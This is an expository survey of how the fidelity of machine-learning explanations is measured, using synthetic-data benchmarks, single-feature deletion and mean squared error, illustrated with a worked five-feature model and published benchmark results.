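# Measuring explanation fidelity with synthetic data, single-feature deletion and mean squared error

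## What explanation fidelity is and three ways to measure it

Explanation fidelity is how accurately an explanation of a machine-learning model describes what the model does. The idea comes from explainable AI, a branch of computer science that tries to make complicated models understandable to people. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, software can list the facts about the applicant that supposedly led to the rejection. The list may sound plausible but be wrong about the model, so researchers have looked for ways to measure its accuracy numerically.

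A model here is a function, learned from data, that turns an input x into an output f(x), such as a price or the probability that a photograph shows a dog. Its features are the separate parts of the input, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test explanations, defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a person can understand.

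The two kinds of explanation that matter most for measuring fidelity are attributions and surrogates. An attribution gives each feature an importance score for one prediction, usually positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if the feature pushed it down. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short linear formula or a small decision tree, fitted to imitate the model under study.

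### How explainers produce their scores

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, ∂f/∂xi, at the given input. A feature scores high if a tiny change to it changes the output a lot. Occlusion makes a larger change by replacing a feature, or a patch of neighbouring features, with a reference value such as zero or grey. The score is the resulting drop in output.

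*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random subsets of the features, records the model's output for each altered input, and fits a short linear formula to the results. The fit gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. The formula's coefficients serve as importance scores, so LIME produces both a surrogate and an attribution.

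SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from a baseline, an input in which every feature has a neutral stand-in value such as zero or the dataset average, and then switches the features to their real values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is switched, averaged over every possible order of switching. With d features, the exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, so most software estimates the values from a sample.

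Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline. It averages the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change in value between the two. Like exact Shapley values, its scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

These recipes can produce very different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the curve has almost flattened by x = 1, where its slope is only about 0.034. The gradient therefore makes the feature look nearly irrelevant, while Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993 to it. Such disagreement also occurs beyond toy functions. The paper cites a comparison of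 six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Choosing whichever of several conflicting explanations looks most sensible selects for plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate plausibility with fidelity, which they call faithfulness, and that an explanation can have one and entirely lack the other.

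They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who see the highlights would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The system would still score well in an experiment that measured only how well users performed.

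An explanation can also seem implausible and still describe the model accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. The explanation was probably right about the classifier, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed a real fault in the model.

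For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want fidelity tests to exclude all human judgement, including people's labels of what a model should have used. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible explanation with low fidelity may be the worst kind.

Fidelity usually can't be measured by comparing each explanation with the true one, because nobody has the true one. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot supply it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to write it down would not need an explanation. Inspecting the model doesn't provide it either. A neural network's parameters are all readable, but they don't include importance scores, and Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a complete description would often have to be the model itself.

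Another difficulty with attributions is that the true scores may not exist until someone chooses a baseline to compare the prediction with. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x1, x2) = x1x2 at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1. Both sets of scores are correct, because each explains the prediction relative to a different baseline.

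Measures of fidelity are therefore indirect, and their results are a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will depart from it somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg think it unproductive to keep proving by counterexample that one method after another is not perfectly faithful. They would rather know whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded notion of fidelity and the distinction between fidelity and plausibility. It adds that passing any check counts as evidence for an explanation only if the check could have refuted it.

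### Three measures and where they sit in the literature

Nauta and colleagues catalogue the tests that do not need human subjects, and three of their entries cover the measures of interest.

- **Controlled Synthetic Data Check.** Researchers build a dataset with a rule of their own choosing, train a model on it, and see whether the explanation picks out the features in the rule. One study in the review used artificial images of flowers in which only the colour of a certain part distinguished the classes, so a good heatmap should light up that part. The check assumes that the model has learned the intended rule, and near-perfect accuracy is the usual evidence for that.
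- **Single Deletion.** The tester deletes, masks or perturbs one feature, records the change in the model's output, restores the feature and goes on to the next. The measure is the correlation between these changes and the importance scores. No special dataset is necessary, only a model that the tester can query.
- **Fidelity.** The model and the explanation receive the same inputs, and the measure is how closely their outputs agree. For classifiers this is often the share of inputs on which both make the same decision. For numerical outputs it can be the mean squared error between the two, or model-explanation MSE.

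"Fidelity" is an unfortunate name for a single test, since many authors use it for the whole property. Nauta and colleagues call that property correctness, which they gloss as "nothing but the truth", and they place the Controlled Synthetic Data Check and Single Deletion under it. They place Fidelity under output-completeness, the extent to which an explanation accounts for the model's output, and warn that agreement between outputs does not establish correctness.

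Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining models. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, and 58% included some quantitative evaluation. The share that measured fidelity is smaller than 58%, because 73 papers quantified only one property, often coherence, the review's term for plausibility.

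Many more measures have since been proposed. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 400 metrics for the evaluation of explainable AI (VXAI) from 362 sources and grouped them into 41 families. The largest family compares explanations with a known answer that comes with the dataset. It draws on 119 works, of which 50 use synthetic data and 69 use human annotations, and the authors treat the human-annotated kind mainly as a test of plausibility. The family closest to Single Deletion, which also includes metrics that perturb several features together, has 10 sources. The family that measures agreement between the outputs of a surrogate and its model has 34. These counts cover works that proposed a metric or a variant of one, so they do not measure how widely each metric is used.

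Dembinsky and colleagues instead combine correctness and completeness under fidelity, arguing that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it leaves out important features or includes irrelevant ones. By this definition, all three measures count as measures of fidelity. They also note that most of the 400 metrics lack a clear threshold for a good score.

### The statistics

Single Deletion rests on correlation. Pearson correlation, written r, describes how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. For lists a and b with averages ā and b̄ it is

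r = Σ(ai − ā)(bi − b̄) / √[Σ(ai − ā)² × Σ(bi − b̄)²]

The correlation r runs from −1 (a perfect downward line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect upward line). Suppose that deleting three features one at a time lowers a model's output by 1, 2 and 3. Importance scores of 10, 20 and 30 give r = 1, although each is ten times too large, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change r. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it either. The correlation is undefined if the scores, or the drops in output, are all identical.

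The common version of rank correlation, Spearman's, replaces each number with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Tied numbers share the average of their ranks. Scores of 1, 2 and 30 have a Pearson correlation of about 0.88 with changes of 1, 2 and 3, but a rank correlation of 1 because both are in the same order.

Mean squared error is the measure to use when the size of the numbers matters. If the model's output on the k-th of n test inputs is f(zk) and the explanation predicts g(zk), then

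MSE = (1/n) Σ (f(zk) − g(zk))²

An MSE of zero means the predictions match the outputs exactly. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the MSE more than several small ones with the same total. Predictions of 10, 20 and 30 for outputs of 1, 2 and 3 have errors of 9, 18 and 27, and an MSE of 378. Whether 378 is large depends on the units, so an MSE for house prices can't be compared with an MSE for probabilities.

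R-squared has no units. It divides the MSE by the variance of the model's outputs, which is the MSE of always predicting their average, and subtracts the result from 1. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. Worse explanations score below 0, with no lower limit. For example, the predictions of 10, 20 and 30 score −566.

### A worked model and four explanations

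A small model makes it possible to see what each measure rewards. It has five features and the formula

f(x) = 4x1 + 2x2 + 3 max(x3, x4)

where max(x3, x4) is the larger of the two values. The feature x5 is part of the input, but the model does not use it. The input to explain is x = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), where the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the baseline is zero for every feature, where the output is 0.

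The features x3 and x4 are awkward because they are redundant. Either one alone contributes the full 3, and having both adds nothing more.

Four candidate explanations divide up the credit as follows.

| Explanation | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

Explanation A consists of the Shapley values, which are easy to check by hand. Whatever order the features are added in, x1 raises the output by 4, x2 raises it by 2 and x5 doesn't change it. Adding x3 raises the output by 3 if x4 hasn't been added yet, and by 0 if it has. Each case occurs in half of the 120 possible orders, so the average for x3 is 1.5, as it is for x4. Splitting the 3 evenly is a reasonable convention, but the formula itself doesn't require it.

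B has the same scores as A for x1 and x2 but gives both redundant features zero. C is B multiplied by ten. D is A with the scores of x1 and x5 swapped, so the unused feature gets the highest score and the feature with the largest coefficient gets zero. D might well be the most convincing of the four to someone who expected x5 to matter. Its scores also add up to 9, like A's, so the total would not reveal the error.

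Any of these lists can also act as a surrogate. Let zi be 1 if feature i keeps its value and 0 if it goes to the baseline. An attribution with scores φ1 to φ5 then predicts the output

g(z) = f(baseline) + φ1z1 + φ2z2 + φ3z3 + φ4z4 + φ5z5

and since the output at the baseline is 0, the prediction is simply the sum of the scores of the features still present. With x2 at zero and everything else in place, for instance, A predicts 4 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 7. This is what lets a single set of scores go through all three measures, even though they ask for different things: the right features, the right pattern of changes, or the right outputs.

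## Synthetic data with known answers

The Controlled Synthetic Data Check compares explanations with a rule that the tester has invented. The procedure has six steps.

1. Write a rule that computes a label from some of the features and leaves the others out.
2. Sample random inputs and label them with the rule.
3. Train a model on these examples.
4. Confirm that the model predicts the labels of new inputs almost perfectly.
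5. Run the explainer on the model.
6. Compare its scores with the features in the rule.

Step 4 is necessary because an explanation that disagrees with the rule may still describe the model correctly if the model predicts badly. High accuracy makes this unlikely, though a model can sometimes predict well using a different rule.

### A formula with four features

Several later benchmarks build on the tables of numbers that Cortez and Embrechts (2013), in *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining models*, made to test their own explainers. Their explainers use sensitivity analysis, which moves a feature through its range and measures how far the output moves. One table, called ssin, has 1,000 rows of four random values. Its rule is

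y = 1/2 sin(πx1/2) + 1/4 sin(πx2/2) + 1/6 sin(πx3/2)

Each sine rises from 0 to 1 as its feature goes from 0 to 1, so each coefficient is the most its feature can add. Dividing the coefficients by their total gives shares of 55% for x1, 27% for x2 and 18% for x3. The fourth feature does not appear in the formula, so its share is zero and a good explainer should rank it last. The two-class version, ssin-2c, replaces the number y with a class label. The same features remain relevant, but the exact percentages no longer apply.

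Even with a numerical label, the percentages are less reliable than the ranking. An example in R Documentation's *Measure input importance (including sensitivity analysis) given a supervised data mining model*, the manual page for Cortez's software, explains a formula directly instead of a trained model. The formula gives x1 a weight of 0.7 and x2 a weight of 0.3, but the software reports shares of 72.3% and 27.7%. Both features have the same distribution, so the gap probably comes from the particular values in the sample. Scoring shouldn't penalize an explainer for a difference of that size.

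Cortez and Embrechts used the same formula in an earlier experiment, in *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, which exposed a weakness in moving one feature at a time. They added a third, irrelevant feature and made a version with three classes, which a neural network predicted with 98.9% accuracy. A correct explanation had to rank x1 above x2 and give x3 exactly zero. Moving one feature at a time, with the others held at their averages, produced this ranking only when the label was a number. A class label changes only when the output crosses a cut-off, so features with quite different weights can produce the same change. Moving all three features together produced the correct ranking in all but four cases, three of which involved a second formula that multiplies x1 and x2.

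All these weights describe a dataset as a whole, and the order of feature importance can differ for a single prediction. In ssin, the input (0.1, 1, 1, 1) gives terms of about 0.08, 0.25 and 0.17. Compared with a baseline of zero, x1 contributes least, although it has the largest weight. To test attributions, a benchmark needs a separate answer for each input.

### Reference scores from a known distribution

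*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a software library that computes such answers. Its labels come from linear, piecewise or curved rules, but one of its answer keys is the set of Shapley values of the trained model. That key is valid whether or not the model learned the rule, but computing it requires knowing the distribution of the features.

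The reason is that a Shapley calculation needs the model's average output when only some of the features are known. For a set S of known features, this is

v(S) = E[f(x′) | x′ matches x on every feature in S]

In a real dataset, few rows or none match a given combination of values, so the average is often a poor guess. When the tester has drawn the features from, say, a Gaussian distribution, a standard formula gives the exact distribution of the missing ones. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is then

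φi = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The explainer's mark is the Pearson correlation between its scores and these values.

Correlated features make the correct scores harder to define, even when the model is known. For example, suppose the model is f(x) = x1 and the data has two features, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ between them. For the input (1, 1), the expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when x1 is known, and ρ when only x2 is known, because a high x2 makes a high x1 more likely. Averaging over the two possible orders gives x1 a Shapley value of 1 − ρ/2 and x2 a value of ρ/2. At ρ = 0.5 the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. At ρ = 0.99 they are 0.505 and 0.495, so x2 gets almost half the credit even though the model ignores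 it.

Liu and colleagues call these expectations observational. The library also offers interventional expectations, which draw the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. In the example, the interventional version gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0 at any ρ. Liu and colleagues recommend this version for explaining why a model refused a loan, and the observational version for finding which features in RNA data drive the response to a drug. The interventional answers suit fidelity better because fidelity is about the model.

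In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on synthetic data generated by a curved rule, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features. SHAPR, a variant of SHAP designed for dependent features, had a correlation of 0.93 with the reference Shapley values. SHAP scored 0.81 and LIME 0.71, while random scores were near zero. breakDown, which picks features greedily by their effect on the output, scored −0.13, worse than random, but it came first on another of the library's measures.

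Liu and colleagues tested explainers on increasingly correlated features, using a version of Single Deletion that averages out the deleted feature. With a linear rule and independent features, most explainers scored above 0.9. At a correlation of ρ = 0.99, LIME's score fell by as much as about 90%. The measure itself may cause part of that drop. When features are nearly copies of each other, the remaining ones almost determine the deleted one, so averaging it out changes very little.

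Artificial distributions can also imitate real data to some extent. Liu and colleagues measured the correlations among the 11 features of a wine-quality dataset, generated Gaussian features with the same correlations, and labelled them by comparison with the real wines. For a decision tree trained on this synthetic data, SHAPR again scored highest on the reference Shapley values, with 0.95, compared with 0.83 for SHAP and 0.75 for LIME. Liu and colleagues still expect a gap between synthetic and real datasets.

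### Planted shapes and colours

A pixel has no fixed meaning across images, so image benchmarks use a location as the known answer. The designer adds an object that determines the label and records which pixels it covers. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023) describes several earlier designs. In one, a model answers a question about a single object in a scene, and an explanation is correct if it highlights only that object. In another, the label depends on whether circles or squares cover more of the image.

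Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the weighted formulas of Cortez and Embrechts to pictures by computing the label from counts of objects:

F(image) = w1 × (number of pattern 1) + w2 × (number of pattern 2) + …

One dataset contains circles, squares and crosses, and another contains circles in three shades. The images are 128 pixels square, with 50,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. The shapes never overlap. One rule gives the three patterns weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, the shares from ssin. Every pixel of a shape has the weight of its pattern, so the answer key records how much each region matters as well as where it is.

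To check the answer key, they needed an explainer they already trusted, and chose LIME partly because it was widely used, with more than 5,000 citations. Their follow-up paper, *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023), used the same kind of key to compare 13 explainers, and LIME ranked in the bottom three on every dataset by both scores. The two results don't fit together easily. The first set of images may have been simple enough to avoid LIME's known trouble with unfamiliar inputs, while the second set may not have been.

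The follow-up used the same shapes on textured backgrounds. The first dataset has a background of regular stripes at minimum and maximum brightness, the second has the same wood texture in every image, and the third uses 5,640 different textures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image model, separately on each dataset and got nearly perfect predictions. They ran the explainers with default settings.

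Two scores measured how closely each heatmap matched the known answer, after both were scaled to sum to 1. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one heatmap into the other by moving importance between pixels, so 0 is perfect. The overlap score sums the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so 1 is perfect. These are the average scores for seven of the explainers.

| Explainer | Distance, stripes | Overlap, stripes | Distance, varied textures | Overlap, varied textures |
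|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| GradCAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.027 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| SHAP | 0.442 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.025 | 0.394 | 0.015 |

Explainers that work backwards from the output through the network's layers did best. Five of the six had the five smallest distances on every dataset. The exception was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image, did poorly. GradCAM, which builds its heatmap from the activity of a late layer, was usually in between.

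On the striped images, the two scores ranked the explainers very differently. Guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient, came first by distance and seventh by overlap, while GradCAM came sixth by distance and second by overlap. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the disagreement to specks of importance on the bright stripes, which count heavily against an explainer in the overlap score but less in the distance score. On the varied textures, guided backpropagation came first by both scores.

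The comparison was meant to identify low-fidelity methods so that researchers could drop them, but it is too narrow to settle which explainers deserve further work.

The experiment used one simple type of network and left every explainer at its default settings. The planted shapes are also the most conspicuous objects in the image, so an explainer that just picked out objects would score well whatever the network did.

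### Benchmarks from 2026

A more cluttered background makes that shortcut harder. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed small circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The task is to identify which of the six kinds of shape is present. The shape's colour, size, rotation and position are random, and every class draws on the same pool of backgrounds, so the background gives no information about the label. The test images use backgrounds that do not appear in the training images. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy.

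The shapes are deliberately small to challenge coarse heatmaps. The last layers of an image network often divide a picture 224 pixels wide into a 7 × 7 grid of cells that each cover 32 × 32 pixels, so a heatmap from such a layer can't trace a smaller shape. Domeniconi and colleagues compared heatmaps with the true outlines by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both maps. It is 1 when the maps are proportional and 0 when they share no highlighted pixels. They used the true outlines mainly to grade other measures of fidelity.

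*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tests five explainers on three tabular tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Each class has its own formula, and a row's label is the class whose formula gives the highest result after random noise is added.

- **Linear.** Each formula is a weighted sum of the first five features. The other 15 are irrelevant.
- **Sparse.** The formulas use the same five features in curved forms or products, such as sin(x1) + x2².
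- **Interaction.** The formulas multiply pairs of features, as in x1x2 + x3, and use six features in all.

Katakam's explainer, AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the model's gradients were strong across the training data, then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average. Katakam compares the explainers on three scores. Rank correlation covers all 20 features. Top-k precision is the share of the k most important features that appear in the explainer's top k. Noise mass is the share of total importance that the explainer assigns to irrelevant features, so lower is better.

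| Explainer | Linear: rank correlation | Linear: top-k | Linear: noise mass | Interaction: rank correlation | Interaction: top-k | Interaction: noise mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |

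LIME fits a linear formula, so it does well when the rule is linear and badly when the rule multiplies features together. Its noise mass on the interaction task was 0.629, not much better than the 0.70 an explainer would get by spreading importance evenly over all 20 features. On the sparse task, AGOP-IxG and SHAP nearly tied on rank correlation and top-k precision, but AGOP-IxG had a much lower noise mass (0.244 against 0.409).

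The rank correlations understate how well the explainers order the features. In the linear task, 15 features tie at a true importance of zero. An explainer that gives those features even slightly different scores cannot exceed a rank correlation of about 0.76, however well it orders the other five. AGOP-IxG's 0.707 is close to that maximum.

A more serious problem is that the answer key for the sparse and interaction tasks favours one definition of importance. Katakam multiplies the slope of the true formula at the input by the feature's value. For a term x2² at x2 = 1, this gives 2, whereas Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero correctly gives 1, the amount the term adds. For a product x1x2 at (1, 1), each feature's score in the key is twice its Integrated Gradients score. An exact Integrated Gradients explanation would therefore be penalised, while AGOP-IxG, like the key, multiplies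 a form of slope by a feature value.

The networks were also less accurate than the procedure requires, at 92%, 85% and 84% on new data. Katakam attributes this to the random noise in the labels and scores only the inputs that the network classified correctly. But the networks for the two harder tasks had fitted their training data perfectly, including the noise, so some of the importance assigned to irrelevant features may accurately describe how those networks behave.

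### How the score can change the winner

In the linear task, LIME did slightly better on top-k precision but worse on the other two scores. A small example can reproduce this kind of reversal. Suppose five pixels in a row have the true importances below, and explainers P and Q each get two of them wrong.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True importance | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
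| P | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

P swaps the scores of pixels 3 and 5, and Q swaps those of pixels 2 and 3. Five ways of comparing P and Q with the truth give these results.

| Score | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | P |
| Overlap | 0.90 | 0.85 | P |
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.92 | P |
| Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.90 | Q |
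| Earth mover's distance | 0.20 | 0.15 | Q |

Top-2 precision ignores everything below second place, so P's mistake does not lower its score. Rank correlation counts a swap among unimportant pixels as heavily as a swap among important ones, and P's swap spans two places. Overlap measures how much importance is in the wrong place, which is 0.10 for P and 0.15 for Q. Earth mover's distance multiplies that amount by the distance it must move. P's 0.10 must move two pixels and Q's 0.15 only one, so Q scores better, with a distance of 0.15 against P's 0.20.

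The right metric depends on what a user will do with the explanation. Someone who reads only the top few features of a loan decision needs those to be correct, and top-k precision measures that. In a heatmap, being off by a few pixels usually does little harm, which is a reason to prefer earth mover's distance to strict overlap. Distance between features makes no sense for most tables, because their columns have no meaningful order.

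### The four explanations of the worked model

Suppose that the worked model's formula, 4x1 + 2x2 + 3 max(x3, x4), also generated the data. The correct features are then x1 to x4, and an explanation names a feature if it gives that feature a nonzero score.

| Explanation | Correct features found | Missed | Wrongly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | none | none |
| B | 2 of 4 | x3, x4 | none |
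| C | 2 of 4 | x3, x4 | none |
| D | 3 of 4 | x1 | x5 |

A is clearly the best, but the order of the others depends on the score. D finds more of the correct features than B, though it misses the one with the largest coefficient. All the features B lists are correct, compared with three of the four D lists. The gap is wider on noise mass, because D assigns 4 of its 9 points (44%) to the unused x5 and B assigns it none.

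D does even worse if we treat the Shapley values as the correct answers, as XAI-Bench does. Its rank correlation with them is −0.68, compared with 0.92 for B. A's correlation is 1, but only because its scores are the Shapley values. C's numbers are ten times too large, but that doesn't affect any of these measures, so C gets the same results as B throughout.

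## Whether the model learned the intended rule

Fidelity is about the rule the model uses, which can differ from the known rule behind a synthetic dataset's labels even if the model never makes a mistake. Suppose the worked model's formula, 4x1 + 2x2 + 3 max(x3, x4), generated the labels, and x1 and x5 are equal in every row. A network trained on these rows could learn that formula, or it could learn one with 4x5 or 2x1 + 2x5 in place of 4x1. All three formulas predict every label exactly, including those of new rows from the same source. If the coefficients of x1 and x5 both start at zero, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, will produce the formula with 2x1 + 2x5, because identical features get identical adjustments.

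If the network relies on x5 alone, explanation D is exactly right, because its scores of 0, 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 4 are that network's Shapley values. Scoring against the data rule still penalizes D for missing x1 and naming x5, and it gives full marks to A, which is wrong because it credits a feature the network does not use.

### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama (2023) named this difficulty in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. When an explanation disagrees with the known answer, the tester can't tell whether the explainer described the model badly or the model learned something else. For example, the synthetic data in the OpenXAI benchmark consists of clusters of points, each with a mask that marks which features count. A neural network trained on such data separated one cluster from its neighbour using a feature that the mask excluded. An explainer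 that identified this feature would be marked wrong under the mask even though it had described the network correctly.

According to Akhavan Rahnama, the problem also affects tests that delete features, randomise a network's weights or rely on human judges. The only exception is a test on a model simple enough to read.

An experiment with image networks shows how hard it can be to tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise geometric shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced dataset, every object appeared equally often on every background. In the imbalanced one, some objects appeared mostly on particular backgrounds. Integrated Gradients put 95% of the importance on the object for a convolutional network trained on balanced images, but 53% for one trained on imbalanced images.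 The second network was still more accurate on its own test images (93% against 86%), probably because the background had become a useful clue.

The result for a vision transformer, a different type of image network, is harder to interpret. Even with balanced training images, Integrated Gradients put only 68% of the importance on the object. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer tends to concentrate less on one part of an image, but Integrated Gradients may also describe transformers less well, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

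### What high accuracy rules out

High accuracy is stronger evidence that a model learned the intended rule when the features are independent, because the model can't use other features to compensate for ignoring a relevant one. If the five features of the worked model are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the outputs have a variance of about 2.17. The best model without x1 then has an MSE of 16/12, or 1.33, and an R-squared of only 0.38. The best model without x2 reaches 0.85, and the best one without x3 or x4 reaches 0.86. A network with an R-squared of 0.99 must therefore use all four of these features.

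The model may also use x5 a little. Adding the term c(x5 − 0.5) to the correct formula gives an MSE of c²/12, so an R-squared of 0.99 still allows a coefficient of about 0.5 on this irrelevant feature. That is small compared with the coefficient of 4 on x1, but an explainer that gives x5 a small score could be describing the model correctly. Classification accuracy is a weaker guarantee, because it depends only on which side of a cut-off the output falls.

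The objection is therefore weak for a table of independent features from which a model predicts almost perfectly. It is much stronger for images, where neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that a network can recognise a square from its corners, its straight edges or its whole area. An answer key that marks the entire square as relevant is correct only if the network uses all of it.

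Zhang and colleagues also produced a network that ignored a planted object. They used only two training images, one for each class, each with a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. Its accuracy was still 100% on the edge objects alone, but fell to 50%, the level of guessing, on the central objects alone. Two images are far too few to indicate how often this happens in realistic training, but they show that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network uses every planted object.

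Equally accurate models can use different information, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Testers can respond to this by explaining a model whose workings they already know.

### Transparent models

*Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2020) generates synthetic classifiers built so that the reason for each decision is known. A tester can therefore catch an explanation that reproduces the classifier's decision but gives the wrong reason for it.

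For tables of numbers, Guidotti's method builds a formula from polynomial terms, which can include functions such as sine. To find the correct scores for an input, it locates the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other. The scores are the formula's slopes with respect to each feature at that point. Suppose the boundary is the circle x1² + x2² = 1. For the input (0.3, 0.4), the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), where the slopes are 1.2 and 1.6, so x2 is somewhat more important than x1. These scores are reliable only if the formula itself is the model under test. If the tester trains a network on data labeled by the formula, it is again unclear whether a mismatch comes from the explanation or the network.

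A classifier that consists only of a formula or a set of rules also has no network layers, so it can't be used to test explainers that work backwards through a network. It can still be used to test explainers that need only inputs and outputs, such as LIME.

Some trained models are simple enough to read directly. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability, so feature i contributes its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, to the sum. Akhavan Rahnama prefers this product to the weight alone, which is the same for every input. Comparisons on simple models distinguish between explainers. *Evaluation of Local Model-Agnostic Explanations Using Ground Truth* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2021) found that a method based on shuffling feature values did best on naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier.

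The product wᵢxᵢ assumes a baseline of zero, so an explainer with a different baseline can correctly give different scores. Akhavan Rahnama raises the broader concern that success on a simple model doesn't show that explainers will work on the complicated models they are meant for.

### AttributionLab

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a more realistic network by hand. Their main network takes an image of several coloured patches on a plain background and identifies the colour that covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many as a small standard image network.

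The basic component detects a single whole number. It uses ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative values with zero. To test whether x is greater than i, the network computes

I>i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

which is 1 for whole numbers above i and 0 for the rest. To detect the number 5, it subtracts I>5 from I>4. For x = 4 the two values are 0 and 0, for x = 5 they are 1 and 0, and for x = 6 they are 1 and 1, so only 5 gives a difference of 1. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, recognise one exact colour. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and the final step turns the counts into probabilities that sum to 1.

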